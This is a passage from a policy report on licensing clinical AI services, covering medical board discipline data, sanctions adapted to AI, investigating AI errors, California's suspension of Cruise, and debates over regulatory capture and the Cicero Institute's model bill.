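Insurers also face a greater risk of simultaneous claims with AI than with doctors. A company that insures 1,000 physicians can expect most of their mistakes to be unrelated. If it insures 20 services that rent the same model, one bad update could bring claims against all 20 in the same month. The insurer might respond by limiting its total exposure to any one model, or by requiring tests before each update. If a state required insurance for a license, a service that failed those tests could lose its coverage, and therefore its license, before any regulator had examined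 it.

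## Could a licensing board discipline an AI system or its deployer?

Only the state can take away an AI service's license, though an insurer can refuse to cover the service. Medical boards are the usual model for revoking licenses. They have a full range of sanctions, but they are slow to use them and miss some doctors who have repeatedly hurt patients.

### A complaint against a physician

Suppose a patient in California complains to the state medical board that her surgeon ignored an infection. The board's staff request the patient's records, and a physician consultant assesses whether the case needs a formal investigation. If it does, investigators gather evidence and an expert reviews the care. The state attorney general's office may then file a formal charge, called an accusation. The surgeon can settle the case or contest the charge at a hearing, and normally keeps practicing in the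 meantime.

Few complaints get that far. The Medical Board of California's *Annual Report 2024-2025* (2025) counts 155,303 licensed physicians and 9,707 complaints in the year to June 2025. The complaint unit closed 7,584 complaints and sent 1,012 to investigators. The attorney general's office filed 239 accusations. The year's 364 disciplinary outcomes, some from older cases, included 98 public reprimands, 122 terms of probation, 88 surrendered licenses and 38 revocations.

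Many of the closures were reasonable. About a third of the closed complaints were duplicates, outside the board's authority or too thin to pursue, and the staff found no violation in another fifth. But they also closed 1,439 complaints because the person who complained didn't respond.

The Medical Board of California's *Enforcement Program Summary* (2026), which has the latest figures, reports that complaints rose 24 percent in the following year, to about 12,000, and that the board revoked 40 licenses. Cases that went through the attorney general's office took an average of 3.1 years. The board also issued 609 citations, but 569 of them related to failed audits of continuing education. The North Carolina Medical Board's *2025 Annual Report* describes a record 3,938 new cases in a state with 65,005 licensees of all kinds.

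### What boards miss

The FSMB counted 8,813 board actions of every kind in 2017, according to MDLinx's *Top disciplinary actions taken by medical boards*. Most were fairly mild. Oshel and Steinbrook's *Ranking of the Rate of State Medical Boards' Serious Disciplinary Actions, 2021-2023*, written for Public Citizen, counts only actions that clearly limited a doctor's ability to practice, of which there were 1,489 in 2017 and 1,196 in 2023. The *FSMB Census of Licensed Physicians in the United States, 2024* (2025) counts 1,082,187 licensed physicians, so boards take roughly one serious action a year for every 900 doctors.

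State medical boards discipline doctors at very different rates. From 2021 to 2023, Ohio's board took 1.82 serious actions a year per 1,000 licensees, while the board in neighboring Indiana took 0.17. Pennsylvania's board for medical doctors, which is now suing Character.AI, reported none in 2023. Oshel and Steinbrook assume that doctors are about equally good everywhere and attribute the differences to the boards. Their measure leaves out probation and counts license holders who may work mainly in another state, but those flaws probably don't explain a tenfold gap between neighbors.

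Medical boards also fail to act against many doctors with long records. By the end of 2023, insurers and others had made at least five malpractice payments each for 9,837 doctors, and three-quarters of those doctors had never faced a board action of any kind. Restrictions by hospitals and similar bodies are stronger evidence than malpractice payments, but boards had acted against only 51.8 percent of the 17,054 doctors restricted for more than 30 days. Even among the 933 doctors whose peers had judged them an immediate threat to health or safety, boards had acted against only 54.1 percent.

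Part of the problem is that many boards don't check the federal database that holds these reports. For $2.50 a year per doctor, the database will alert a board to each new report, but in 2023, 32 boards had no doctors enrolled. Reform has also been slow. McIntosh, Oetterer and DuBois (2026) report in *Empowering Change* that their team's 56 recommendations on egregious wrongdoing have not been adopted by boards on a national scale.

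A regulator that waited for complaints would probably do even worse with AI. Members of the public filed almost two-thirds of California's complaints, and a patient who gets bad advice from a chatbot may never find out it was bad. The regulator would need data from the company whether or not anyone had complained.

### Translating the sanctions

Under Bressman and colleagues' scheme, as set out in a table published by Penn LDI, a digital board could put an AI system on probation, require patches or extra guardrails, and suspend or revoke its license. The Cicero Institute's bill gives the director of the state licensing agency much the same powers over the company, and also lets the director fine it. The bill doesn't list the power to order software fixes, but the director could probably make them a condition of probation.

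| Sanction | For a physician | For an AI service | Main weakness with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reprimand | A public warning | A public notice naming the company, model and version | Few patients will see it |
| Probation | Monitoring for a set period | Frequent reports and outside audits | The company supplies the data |
| Retraining | Courses or supervised practice | A patch, tested before release | The patch may cause a new fault |
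| Restriction | Loss of prescribing rights, for example | A narrower scope | The model can still give advice outside it |
| Suspension | No practice for a period | A shutdown of the service or one version | Every patient loses it at once |
| Revocation | Loss of the license | A ban on the company, the model or both | Either may return under a new name |

Some of these measures work better on software than on people. A regulator could test a patched system a thousand times on the case that went wrong, while a board can't easily tell whether a course on prescribing has changed a doctor's habits. A restriction on what the system can order takes effect immediately and doesn't depend on willpower. A public notice also helps other hospitals that use the same model, if it identifies the version.

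The penalty has to deter the company, since the model has nothing to lose, and it has to be larger than what the company gains by breaking the rules. A $10,000 fine won't deter a company that saves $2 million by skipping a round of safety tests.

Blame must also fall on a person or an organization. A family whose father died after bad advice from an AI system won't get much satisfaction from learning that the state has revoked the license for that version. They may want to know who released it and whether that person had seen the test results. The Cicero Institute's bill doesn't expressly let the director bar an executive from running another AI company, and its criminal background check might not reveal that the same people had lost an AI license in another state.

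### The same fault in every copy

Suppose an AI service has a million encounters a year, and a fault causes serious harm in 1 of every 5,000. The service would harm about 200 people a year. If the state took 3.1 years to reach a sanction, as California does in its more serious cases against doctors, the service would harm about 620 people in that time. A doctor with the same error rate and 4,000 visits a year would harm two or three.

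A state needs to be able to limit an AI service before a disciplinary case ends. Medical boards can suspend a doctor in an emergency. In California, 56 orders suspended or restricted doctors while their cases were pending in 2024–25, and half of those orders concerned illness or abuse of drugs or alcohol. For AI, the trigger would more likely be a sudden rise in errors. The Cicero Institute's bill treats any discipline as a contested case under the state's administrative procedure law. Such laws generally allow an emergency suspension before the hearing, but the bill doesn't set out when the director should use one.

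Suspending the service can also hurt people. Suppose it manages blood pressure for 200,000 patients, and a tenth of them run out of pills in the month after a shutdown. The state would have interrupted treatment for 20,000 people to stop a fault that was harming about 17 a month. Most of the 20,000 would be fine after a short gap, so the shutdown might still be right. But it is a much harder decision than whether to suspend one surgeon whose colleagues can see her patients.

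The regulator would often do better to stop only the failing function, close the service to new patients, or order a return to the previous version. If it has to shut down the whole service, someone needs to take over the patients' care. The bill requires a continuity plan for insolvency, revocation or a company's exit from the market, and gives the company 72 hours to transfer its patient data to a custodian. That list doesn't include suspension, and the bill doesn't expressly require the company to find patients another clinician.

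If one state disciplined an AI system, other states would need to know quickly. The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) runs a service that tells boards within 24 hours when another state has disciplined one of their doctors. The bill has no equivalent for AI, where the warning would be more urgent because a faulty model is probably already in use in other states, while a disciplined doctor may not be practicing in them.

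### What an investigator would need

If an AI service missed a man's colon cancer and he complained to the state, an investigator would first need the transcript of his conversation and any medical records the system consulted. She would also need the version of the model he used, its prompt and its settings.

With all of that, she could replay the encounter. Language models usually choose their words with some randomness, so she should run it several hundred times. If the system attributed his symptoms to hemorrhoids without recommending a doctor in 190 of 200 runs, the fault would be systematic. If it did so in only 6, he was unlucky, but a 3 percent failure rate on such cases could still be serious across a million encounters. She could then change his age or wording to see who else was at risk.

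The Cicero Institute's bill partly addresses this by requiring companies to keep a copy of each version for two years. But the requirement doesn't cover transcripts, so the investigator would have to rely on other laws about medical records. Two years is also too short. The man in the example learned of the mistake after 14 months. California then takes an average of 162 days to process a complaint and 549 days for the kind of investigation his case would probably get. Unless the investigator obtained the copy early, the company could legally delete it before she finished.

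The exemption for third-party models that a company can't access leaves a larger gap, and it gives companies that don't want to leave evidence a reason to rent a model. The director can subpoena testimony and documents, possibly from the model's supplier, but a subpoena can't recover a version the supplier has deleted.

The exemption is practical, since a small company can't hand over weights it has never had. But an investigator doesn't need the weights if she can run the model. A state could deny a deployer a license unless its supplier agreed to keep retired versions available for inspection for, say, five years. Some suppliers might refuse to sell to clinics on those terms. The requirement might also count as a new barrier to market entry under the bill, in which case six of the nine advisory board members would have to approve it.

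The bill's rule on incident reports is stronger. Companies must report deaths, serious harm, material near misses, malfunctions that affect clinical output and failures in patient data. Near misses are useful to report because they often reveal a problem before it harms anyone. But the bill sets no deadline for these reports, so the director would have to add one by rule. Companies also can't report errors they don't know about, such as a missed cancer.

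Statistical audits could find some of those cases. Suppose 1 percent of the people a service advises to stay home normally end up in an emergency room within a week, and the rate rises to 1.2 percent after an update. If the service gives that advice to 80,000 people a month, emergency visits would rise from about 800 to 960, far more than chance would normally produce. For a doctor who gives the same advice to 4,000 people a year, visits would rise from about 40 to 48, which could easily be due to chance.

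The audits the bill describes in detail cover the steering of patients to a company's affiliates rather than safety. To monitor safety, the director would depend mostly on the company's annual report and any further audits authorized by rule. To run the emergency-room comparison, a state would have to link the company's logs to hospital records.

### Do regulators have the expertise?

Licensing board members already work outside their training when they discipline professionals. Allensworth and Gallagher (2025), in *Doctors Playing Lawyers*, point out that judges and juries decide most American legal cases, while licensing boards decide accusations of dangerous or incompetent practice. A doctor on a medical board at least knows what good care looks like, but to discipline an AI service, she would also have to judge whether a company tested an update properly.

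The FSMB advises medical boards to collaborate with experts on AI and warns them against trying to regulate outside their authority. The Cicero Institute's bill gives the job to a separate agency, but it doesn't guarantee that the agency will have technical knowledge either. The bill requires the agency to have an ethicist but doesn't require it to employ an engineer, and a governor could fill the advisory board's four expert seats with ethicists and hospital administrators.

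A licensing board could have difficulty hiring an experienced AI engineer. California's medical board is still recruiting physician reviewers, and in July 2026 it had five vacancies in the unit that monitors doctors on probation. Experienced AI engineers cost far more than the $75 an hour it pays its medical consultants. Several states could share a laboratory that replays cases, or the regulator could charge companies for outside investigators, which would require a rule that a company can't choose who investigates it.

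### How California suspended Cruise

Driverless cars are a working precedent, because the same software drives a whole fleet and a state can withdraw the company's permission to use it. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a human driver, testing without one, and offering a service to the public. The Public Utilities Commission decides whether a company may carry paying passengers. The DMV's permits also restrict where and how the cars drive. In 2021 Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, got its first permit for public service, which covered parts of San Francisco between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. at up to 30 miles an hour.

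On August 10, 2023, the California Public Utilities Commission let Cruise charge for driverless rides in San Francisco at any hour. A week later, one of its cars collided with a fire truck. The DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet, to no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 at night, and the company agreed. The cut exposed fewer people to any fault, but the remaining cars ran the same software.

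On October 2, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her and stopped. The car's software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise met DMV officials the next day. The officials later said the video they saw ended when the car first stopped, and that the company hadn't told them about the dragging. They learned of it from another government agency and received the full video on October 13. Cruise maintained that it had shown them the whole recording. A law firm hired by the company found that employees had tried to play it, but that connection problems might have kept officials from seeing it clearly. The employees knew about the dragging but didn't point it out.

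On October 24, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and public service, effective immediately. Its reasons included the danger to the public and the company's misrepresentation of safety information. Cruise could still test cars with a human driver. The commission suspended Cruise's passenger service the same day, and two days later the company stopped driverless operations across the country. In November, Cruise recalled 950 cars to correct the software, and its chief executive resigned.

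Cruise found a fix for the software within weeks, but it never resumed driverless rides in California. It later agreed to pay a $1.5 million federal civil penalty over its crash reports and a $500,000 criminal fine for a false report. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

The DMV suspended Cruise only 22 days after the crash, partly because the danger was unusually easy to establish. Police had attended the crash and a camera had recorded it, but officials still depended on the company for the video. The medical equivalent would be a transcript that ended just before the dangerous advice, and there might be no other agency to tell the regulator about the rest. A clinical license should therefore make concealment a ground for suspension in itself, as California did with Cruise.

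California has since worked on sanctions less severe than a full suspension. In April 2025, the DMV proposed overhauling its rules to allow limits on a company's fleet size, locations, speeds or driving conditions. A separate law that took effect in July 2026 lets police send the company a notice of noncompliance when one of its driverless cars breaks a traffic law. Previously, officers had no clear way to ticket a car without a driver.

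A clinical regulator could similarly cap the number of patients a service treats, remove a drug from its list or restrict the service to clinics with a nurse on site. It would need these smaller steps even more than the DMV does, because a patient in a rural county might wait weeks for another appointment, while Cruise's passengers could call a taxi the same night its cars came off the road.

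## Does licensing protect the public or entrench incumbents?

Licensing would let a state shut down dangerous AI services, but it would also let the state keep safe ones off the market. Economists have long suspected that licensing excludes more safe providers than its supporters admit. Doctors and therapists could use it to exclude AI, and large AI companies could use it to exclude smaller ones.

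### The economists' complaint and the usual reply

A license requirement reduces the number of people who can offer a service, so those who already have one can charge more. In 1945 Milton Friedman and Simon Kuznets compared the incomes of American doctors and dentists and concluded that barriers to entering medicine had helped raise doctors' pay. Friedman later argued in *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962) that states should stop licensing even physicians.

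License holders also care much more about the rules than their customers do. A dentist may drive to the state capital to testify about who can clean teeth, while a patient who would save $20 a year probably never hears about the hearing. George Stigler generalized this in 1971, arguing that industries usually come to control their regulators because a small group shares the gains from regulation while the costs are spread thinly over everyone else. Economists call this regulatory capture.

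The usual defense of licensing is that customers can't judge quality in advance. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a patient who can't tell beforehand whether an unlicensed doctor will operate safely. If careful and careless practitioners look alike, patients will pay them the same, and nobody earns more by training longer. Licensing can solve that problem by requiring everyone to train.

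Patients may find AI even harder to judge. Suppose one chatbot makes a serious error in 1 of every 100 answers and another in 1 of every 1,000. A patient who asks each chatbot five questions has a 95 percent chance of getting no serious errors from the first and a 99.5 percent chance of getting none from the second. She could rarely tell them apart, even if she recognized every error.

### What licensing does to pay, jobs and quality

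About one in five employed American adults has an occupational license, up from roughly 5 percent of workers in the early 1950s. *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States* (Kleiner and Soltas, 2022) uses evidence from occupations that some states license and others don't. Minnesota licenses dental assistants, for example, but Wisconsin doesn't. The paper compares pay and employment where an unusually large or small share of workers held a license, allowing for differences between states and between occupations.

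Kleiner and Soltas estimate that licensing an occupation raised wages by 15 percent and hours per worker by 3 percent, but reduced employment in it by 29 percent. They also estimate that licensing reduced the total value that workers and customers got from the occupation by about 12 percent. Customers valued the licensed service more, which offset 80 percent of the price increase.

Workers bore about 70 percent of the loss, which seems to contradict Friedman. Higher wages covered only about 60 percent of what the required training cost them. But states often exempt existing workers from new requirements, so those workers get the higher wages while later entrants pay for the training. The same could happen with AI if a state licensed the first companies under an easy test and let them keep their licenses after making the test harder.

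These results provide little evidence about medicine. Every state licenses physicians, so there is no unlicensed state to compare with, and Kleiner and Soltas say their main findings don't cover doctors or lawyers. When they extrapolate to occupations that every state licenses, licensing appears to raise what customers will pay by 50 percent, enough to make it worthwhile. This estimate is only suggestive, partly because their model assumes that customers value training correctly. A patient might pay more for a licensed doctor simply because she trusts licenses.

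More recent data also come mainly from outside medicine. *How State Occupational Licenses Affect Jobs and Salaries*, from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, found that a 10 percent increase in restrictions between 2017 and 2022 raised hourly wages by 3.3 percent and cut employment by 4.4 percent. Both effects were concentrated in low-wage jobs.

Research on nurse practitioners is closer to the question about AI, because it covers what happens when a state lets someone other than a doctor do some of a doctor's work. In 2014 Kleiner and three colleagues compared states with different rules on what nurse practitioners could do without a physician. Stricter rules raised the price of a child's routine checkup by 3 to 16 percent, with no detectable effect on infant mortality or malpractice premiums. Guha and colleagues cite the study as evidence that quality improves less and less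 as requirements get stricter. But infant mortality is a crude measure of the quality of a checkup, so it might not have reflected worse care.

A 2022 study by economists David Chan and Yiqun Chen was less favorable to nurse practitioners. In 44 emergency departments run by the Department of Veterans Affairs, nurse practitioners used more resources than doctors and had worse results on average. But in 38 percent of randomly chosen pairs of a nurse practitioner and a doctor, the nurse practitioner did better. A professional title is therefore a fairly weak guide to how well a particular person performs. A state could do better with AI by testing each system instead of deciding whether AI as a category is good enough.

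The best evidence in favor of licensing comes from midwifery. *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson, Brown and colleagues, 2020) compares states and cities that began licensing midwives at different times between 1900 and 1940. Licensing reduced deaths among mothers by 7 to 8 percent and may have slightly reduced deaths among infants. If 700 of every 100,000 mothers died, roughly typical for the period, licensing would have saved about 50 of them.

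Those laws often set a minimum standard where there had been none. Most patient-facing AI is in a similar position now, so a first basic requirement could do much more good than a tenth. A license can also let new practitioners in. The economist Kiser found that home births rose by 20 to 30 percent when states began licensing midwives who weren't nurses, with little evidence that the health of mothers or babies changed. An AI license would work in much the same way in a state whose practice acts currently keep AI out.

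### The dentists and the teeth whiteners

In the 1990s, dentists in North Carolina began whitening teeth, and many made good money from it. By 2003, people who weren't dentists were offering the service for less, sometimes from kiosks in shopping malls. Dentists complained to the state's dental board, mostly about the low prices and rarely about harm to customers.

In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. Federal Trade Commission* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court described a board on which practicing dentists, elected by other dentists, held six of the eight seats. A dentist led the board's investigation of teeth whiteners who weren't dentists, and neither the hygienist nor the consumer representative on the board took part. Starting in 2006, the board sent at least 47 letters telling the whiteners and their suppliers to stop, often warning that unlicensed dentistry is a crime.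 It also suggested that malls consider expelling whitening kiosks. The whiteners left the market, even though the state's dental practice act didn't mention teeth whitening.

The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces antitrust law, accused the board of unfairly suppressing competition. The board replied that it was a state agency and that antitrust law doesn't apply to a state's own decisions. The Court held, by six votes to three, that a board controlled by people who compete in the market can't rely on that immunity unless the state actively supervises what the board does.

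For supervision to count, the supervisor must review the substance of a decision and be able to veto or change it. The state must actually make a decision, not just have the power to intervene. The supervisor also can't compete in the market. A board of practitioners can still restrict competition under these conditions, but a state official has to take responsibility for the restriction.

A medical board would face the same problem if it mailed threats to AI companies on its own initiative. The ruling already helped Teladoc in its dispute with the Texas board. Pennsylvania's medical board took a safer course with Character.AI by going to court, where a judge will decide what the law forbids. The ruling doesn't apply to legislatures, however, because a legislature acts as the state itself and needs no supervisor. Illinois lawmakers could ban AI therapy without antitrust risk, even if therapists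 had asked for the ban and stood to gain from it.

### Are doctors and therapists keeping out a rival?

Some investors are sure that professional associations are protecting incumbents. Caliri and Kennedy, in *A Vision for Healthcare AI in America*, call the National Association of Social Workers "the cartel" behind the Illinois ban and accuse the American Medical Association of hiding its opposition to AI behind a concern for safety. They don't discuss the safety reasons for either position. Their paper comes from 8VC, a venture capital firm that invests in health technology, so they also have a financial interest.

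Therapists benefit if nobody can sell a cheaper substitute, but the danger may still be real. The Federal Trade Commission had considerable evidence that teeth whitening by non-dentists was safe. Nobody has comparable evidence about AI therapists, and families have sued over suicides that followed long conversations with chatbots. Lawmakers could have worried about those cases without prompting from a professional association.

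A restriction's terms give a better clue to its purpose than who supports it. A state concerned mainly with safety would leave some way to show that a product is good. Vermont does this with its exceptions for studies and prescribed software, but Illinois's law has no such exceptions. One would expect that omission if therapists had written the law, although a cautious legislature acting quickly might have written the same thing.

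The evidence on doctors is also mixed. Members of Utah's medical board compete with the prescription service they asked the state to suspend, and the AMA wants clinical AI to work under a physician. But doctors often renew prescriptions between visits for no extra pay, so the Utah members may have had little income at stake. Several of their concerns about particular drugs also turned out to be reasonable.

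Professionals may not be able to pass the test they want AI to take. Caliri and Kennedy give the example of LumineticsCore, an eye-disease program formerly called IDx-DR, which the FDA required to catch at least 85 percent of diabetic retinopathy cases. They cite studies in which ophthalmologists caught 77 percent at best and perhaps as few as 33 percent, and they note that only about half of eligible Medicare patients get screened.

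If doctors screen 50 of 100 people with the disease and catch 77 percent of those cases, they find 38 or 39. A program that caught only 70 percent but reached 90 people would find 63, yet the FDA's threshold would have kept it off the market. This comparison ignores false alarms, and a patient with easy access to a good ophthalmologist might be worse off with the program. LumineticsCore did meet the threshold, but nobody can count the companies that decided not to apply because of it.

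### What a license costs a small company

Established AI companies can benefit from licensing even if they complain about it, because many of its costs don't depend on how many patients a company has. Suppose a state license costs $300,000 a year for testing, audits, record-keeping and a part-time medical director. A company with 300,000 patients in the state pays $1 per patient, while one with 3,000 pays $100.

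If both companies earn $40 per patient before these costs, the small one loses $60 on each patient and needs 7,500 patients to break even. A sensible state safety rule capping new services at 5,000 patients during the trial period could make this worse, because the company would lose $100,000 a year even at the cap. Only companies with rich investors or another source of income could afford to wait out the trial.

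Part of this disadvantage is unavoidable. A trial needs about 3,000 cases without a serious error to show an error rate below 1 in 1,000, however small the company is. A state can make its fees proportional to the number of patients, but it can't let a startup test fewer cases without accepting more risk. The state could pay for shared testing, so that ten small companies using the same model for the same task didn't each have to run a full trial.

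Another option is to exempt small companies. Guha and colleagues discuss a 2023 bill by Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham that would have required licenses only from dominant online platforms. They object that OpenAI was fairly obscure before it released ChatGPT, so size is a poor guide to which company will matter next. A simpler objection in health care is that a wrong insulin dose is just as dangerous from a company with 3,000 patients as from a larger one.

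### Who gains from a single national license?

AI health companies have begun lobbying federal officials for a national license, arguing that state-by-state approval slows innovation, according to GRIP's *AI firms push national licensing system amid clinical liability questions*, which cites the trade publication Inside Health Policy. Caliri and Kennedy similarly complain that different state rules turn one national market into 50, and they want federal law to override state bans on particular uses of AI.

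Duplicated tests are wasteful, and some of the academics who want to license AI object to them too. But the savings from a single national license depend heavily on a company's size. Suppose each state license still costs $300,000 a year and a national license costs $3 million because a federal agency demands more evidence.

| Company | State licenses | National license |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 patients in one state | $100 per patient | $1,000 per patient |
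| 15 million patients in 50 states | $1 per patient | 20 cents per patient |

In this example the national license is cheaper only for a company that operates in more than ten states. It would cut the large company's costs by 80 percent and probably put the small one out of business. If the national license cost no more than a state one, the small company would lose nothing. A federal law could also keep state licenses available for companies that want to stay local.

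A national license also raises the question of what replaces the state rules. According to Penn LDI, the academics behind one federal proposal would accept overriding state law only if Congress set a real federal standard. A company might be happy to see state law overridden without one. Overriding state law or setting a federal standard would probably take an act of Congress. Koonin notes that the president's June 2026 order on frontier models rules out reading it as authorizing mandatory licensing.

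### Models that anyone can download

Licensing could also affect open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. A clinic or startup can use them to offer AI care without paying a large AI company for access. Whether these models remain available under licensing depends mostly on who needs the license.

The Cicero Institute's model bill doesn't require a license to develop, own or privately run a model that nobody markets or deploys for patient care. A university could publish a medical model for free, and only the companies that used it to treat patients would have to apply for a license.

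If the state licensed each model instead, someone would have to apply for the license. A university that gives a model away has little reason to spend $3 million on an application. A startup could pay for the tests, but its rivals could then use the approved model without sharing the cost, so each company would prefer to wait for another to apply. A regulator could solve this by charging every deployer a small fee and using the money to test popular open-weight models itself.

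Open-weight models also make enforcement easier, because a deployer can keep its own copy of the exact version it used and an investigator can replay a harmful conversation years later. Guha and colleagues add that open access helps outsiders find faults, although it also gives more people the chance to misuse a model. A rule that pushed clinics toward a few closed models would reduce that outside scrutiny.

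### Is licensing AI feasible?

Guha and colleagues doubt that a licensing agency could do its job well even if it avoided regulatory capture. Most of the proposals they assess would require licenses for powerful general-purpose models or for AI in high-risk uses. Some of their objections are weaker when applied to a license for a single clinical task.

Some argue that a regulator can't easily set a standard for a model without knowing what people will use it for. Crash tests work because they imitate real crashes, but a general-purpose model has no typical use to imitate. A license that only allows a system to adjust three blood pressure drugs mostly avoids this problem, because the regulator knows the task and roughly who the patients are.

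Their doubts about enforcement apply much better to AI. Federal law requires sponsors of clinical trials to report their results and sets fines of thousands of dollars a day for late reports. In one sample, the sponsors of nearly 55 percent of trials broke the rules, and officials avoided punishing anyone. A state agency with a few employees could easily do as badly at enforcing annual reporting by AI companies.

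Companies can also redesign a product to stay just outside a rule. When the United States restricted exports of powerful chips to China, Nvidia made slower ones that fell below the limit. An AI company could do much the same under the Cicero Institute's bill, which exempts advice about chronic conditions. A popular general-purpose chatbot could answer many of the same questions as a licensed service without paying for a license. The largest AI companies might gain more from that exemption than from any rule that made licenses expensive.

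Guha and colleagues suggest that governments run regulatory sandboxes before creating a licensing system, so that officials and companies can learn what to test. Utah has done roughly this. Its trial has already shown that the drug list and the liability terms needed changing, which would have been harder if the legislature had written them into a permanent license.

### Do the rules against capture work?

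To keep doctors from controlling the regulator, the Cicero Institute's bill requires new limits on AI services to win a two-thirds board vote and pass a least-restrictive test. The bill also presumes that AI services within its scope are authorized unless someone identifies a specific risk backed by data.

These protections seem stronger than the threat from doctors requires. Clinicians hold only four of the nine seats, the governor can remove any of them, and the board can't adopt a rule by itself. The other five members could outvote them under a simple majority. The two-thirds requirement counts all nine members, so an absence has the same effect as a vote against the restriction.

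People from the AI industry may be best placed to use this rule. The bill doesn't bar people who work for or own shares in a licensed company from the board's four expert seats. If all four experts had ties to the industry, they could block a restriction that every clinician and the public member supported. The bill leaves such conflicts of interest to state ethics laws, which might prevent some of this.

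Antitrust law wouldn't help much either. The *Dental Examiners* ruling matters when a board excludes competitors. A board that blocked every new safety rule would leave the market open, so there would usually be no restraint on competition to challenge.

The evidence requirement has a similar bias, because the company holds most of the data about its errors and the director needs substantial evidence before adopting a restriction. Penn LDI warns of companies that write their own benchmarks, persuade regulators to accept them, and deploy first while promising to study the results later. The bill lets the director accept accreditation from outside organizations as proof that a service meets the benchmarks. That could save the state money, but it would be a weak check if the industry paid for and ran the accreditor.

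Still, the clauses could protect small AI companies from large ones. Suppose a company that has finished a 30,000-case trial urges the director to require the same of every new applicant. The proposal would need six votes and evidence that no lighter rule would be enough. A state could keep that protection but exempt emergency safety rules from the two-thirds vote for, say, a year. It could also bar anyone with a financial stake in a licensed company from the expert seats, and add a second or third public member. North Carolina's experience suggests that public members also need the right to take part in investigations, since the dental board's consumer representative had no role in the investigation at issue.

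### Who is behind the bill?

Joe Lonsdale, a technology investor, founded the Cicero Institute and leads 8VC, the firm that published Caliri and Kennedy's paper. The institute is open about wanting to help investors. Its *Unleashing Clinical AI*, written for companies, presents the two-thirds vote and the limit on damages under the heading "Investor Certainty & Anti-Protectionism" and promises investors enough certainty to put significant capital into autonomous health care.

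The bill would also make a license worth a lot of money. If insurers would cover a medically necessary service from a human, they couldn't refuse to pay for it merely because a licensed AI company provided it. Stigler's theory predicts that licensed companies would then defend that value by favoring tougher rules for newcomers. The bill's statement of purpose warns against protecting "traditional healthcare professions", but not against protecting AI companies.

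The arguments for the bill could still be right. A law that enriches investors could also help patients in places without doctors, just as a safety rule that protects doctors' incomes can also help patients. But a legislature that distrusts doctors' advice about AI because of their financial interest should be equally skeptical of the institute's advice.

### Other states' licenses, and certificates

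The bill generally requires a state to accept an unrestricted AI license from another state with similar protections. In the earlier example, a company operating in ten states could pay $300,000 instead of $3 million, and a company that stayed in one state wouldn't have to buy a national license. This system is probably better for small companies than a single federal license.

The bill also gives states a reason to compete for applicants. License fees are meant to cover the agency's costs, and any state start-up funding ends once they do. An agency known for being difficult could lose applicants, and the fees that fund it, to a neighboring state. A common examination would limit the damage, because states could then compete on speed and service without lowering the standard.

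Friedman preferred certification, which restricts who may use a title but not who may do the work. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Occupational Licensing* recommends that states consider replacing mandatory licenses with voluntary certificates. It also supports sunset laws, which make a licensing requirement lapse or face review after a set period. Sunset laws would suit AI better than most occupations because the right test may change every year.

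A certificate would suit an AI service that helps people sleep better or prepare questions for their doctor. Patients could look for certified services, and a startup could begin without a certificate. The Cicero Institute's bill allows something similar, since an exempt service can choose to get a license so it can bill separately for its work. If insurers paid only for licensed services, many companies would seek a license even though the law didn't require one.

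Certification works much less well for a service that prescribes drugs or decides whether someone with chest pain should go to the hospital. People in pain at night are unlikely to check for a certificate, and the poorest would be the most likely to use an uncertified service because it was free. A state could require a license for those tasks and offer certificates for the rest, though it would have to watch for companies that call a prescribing service a coach.
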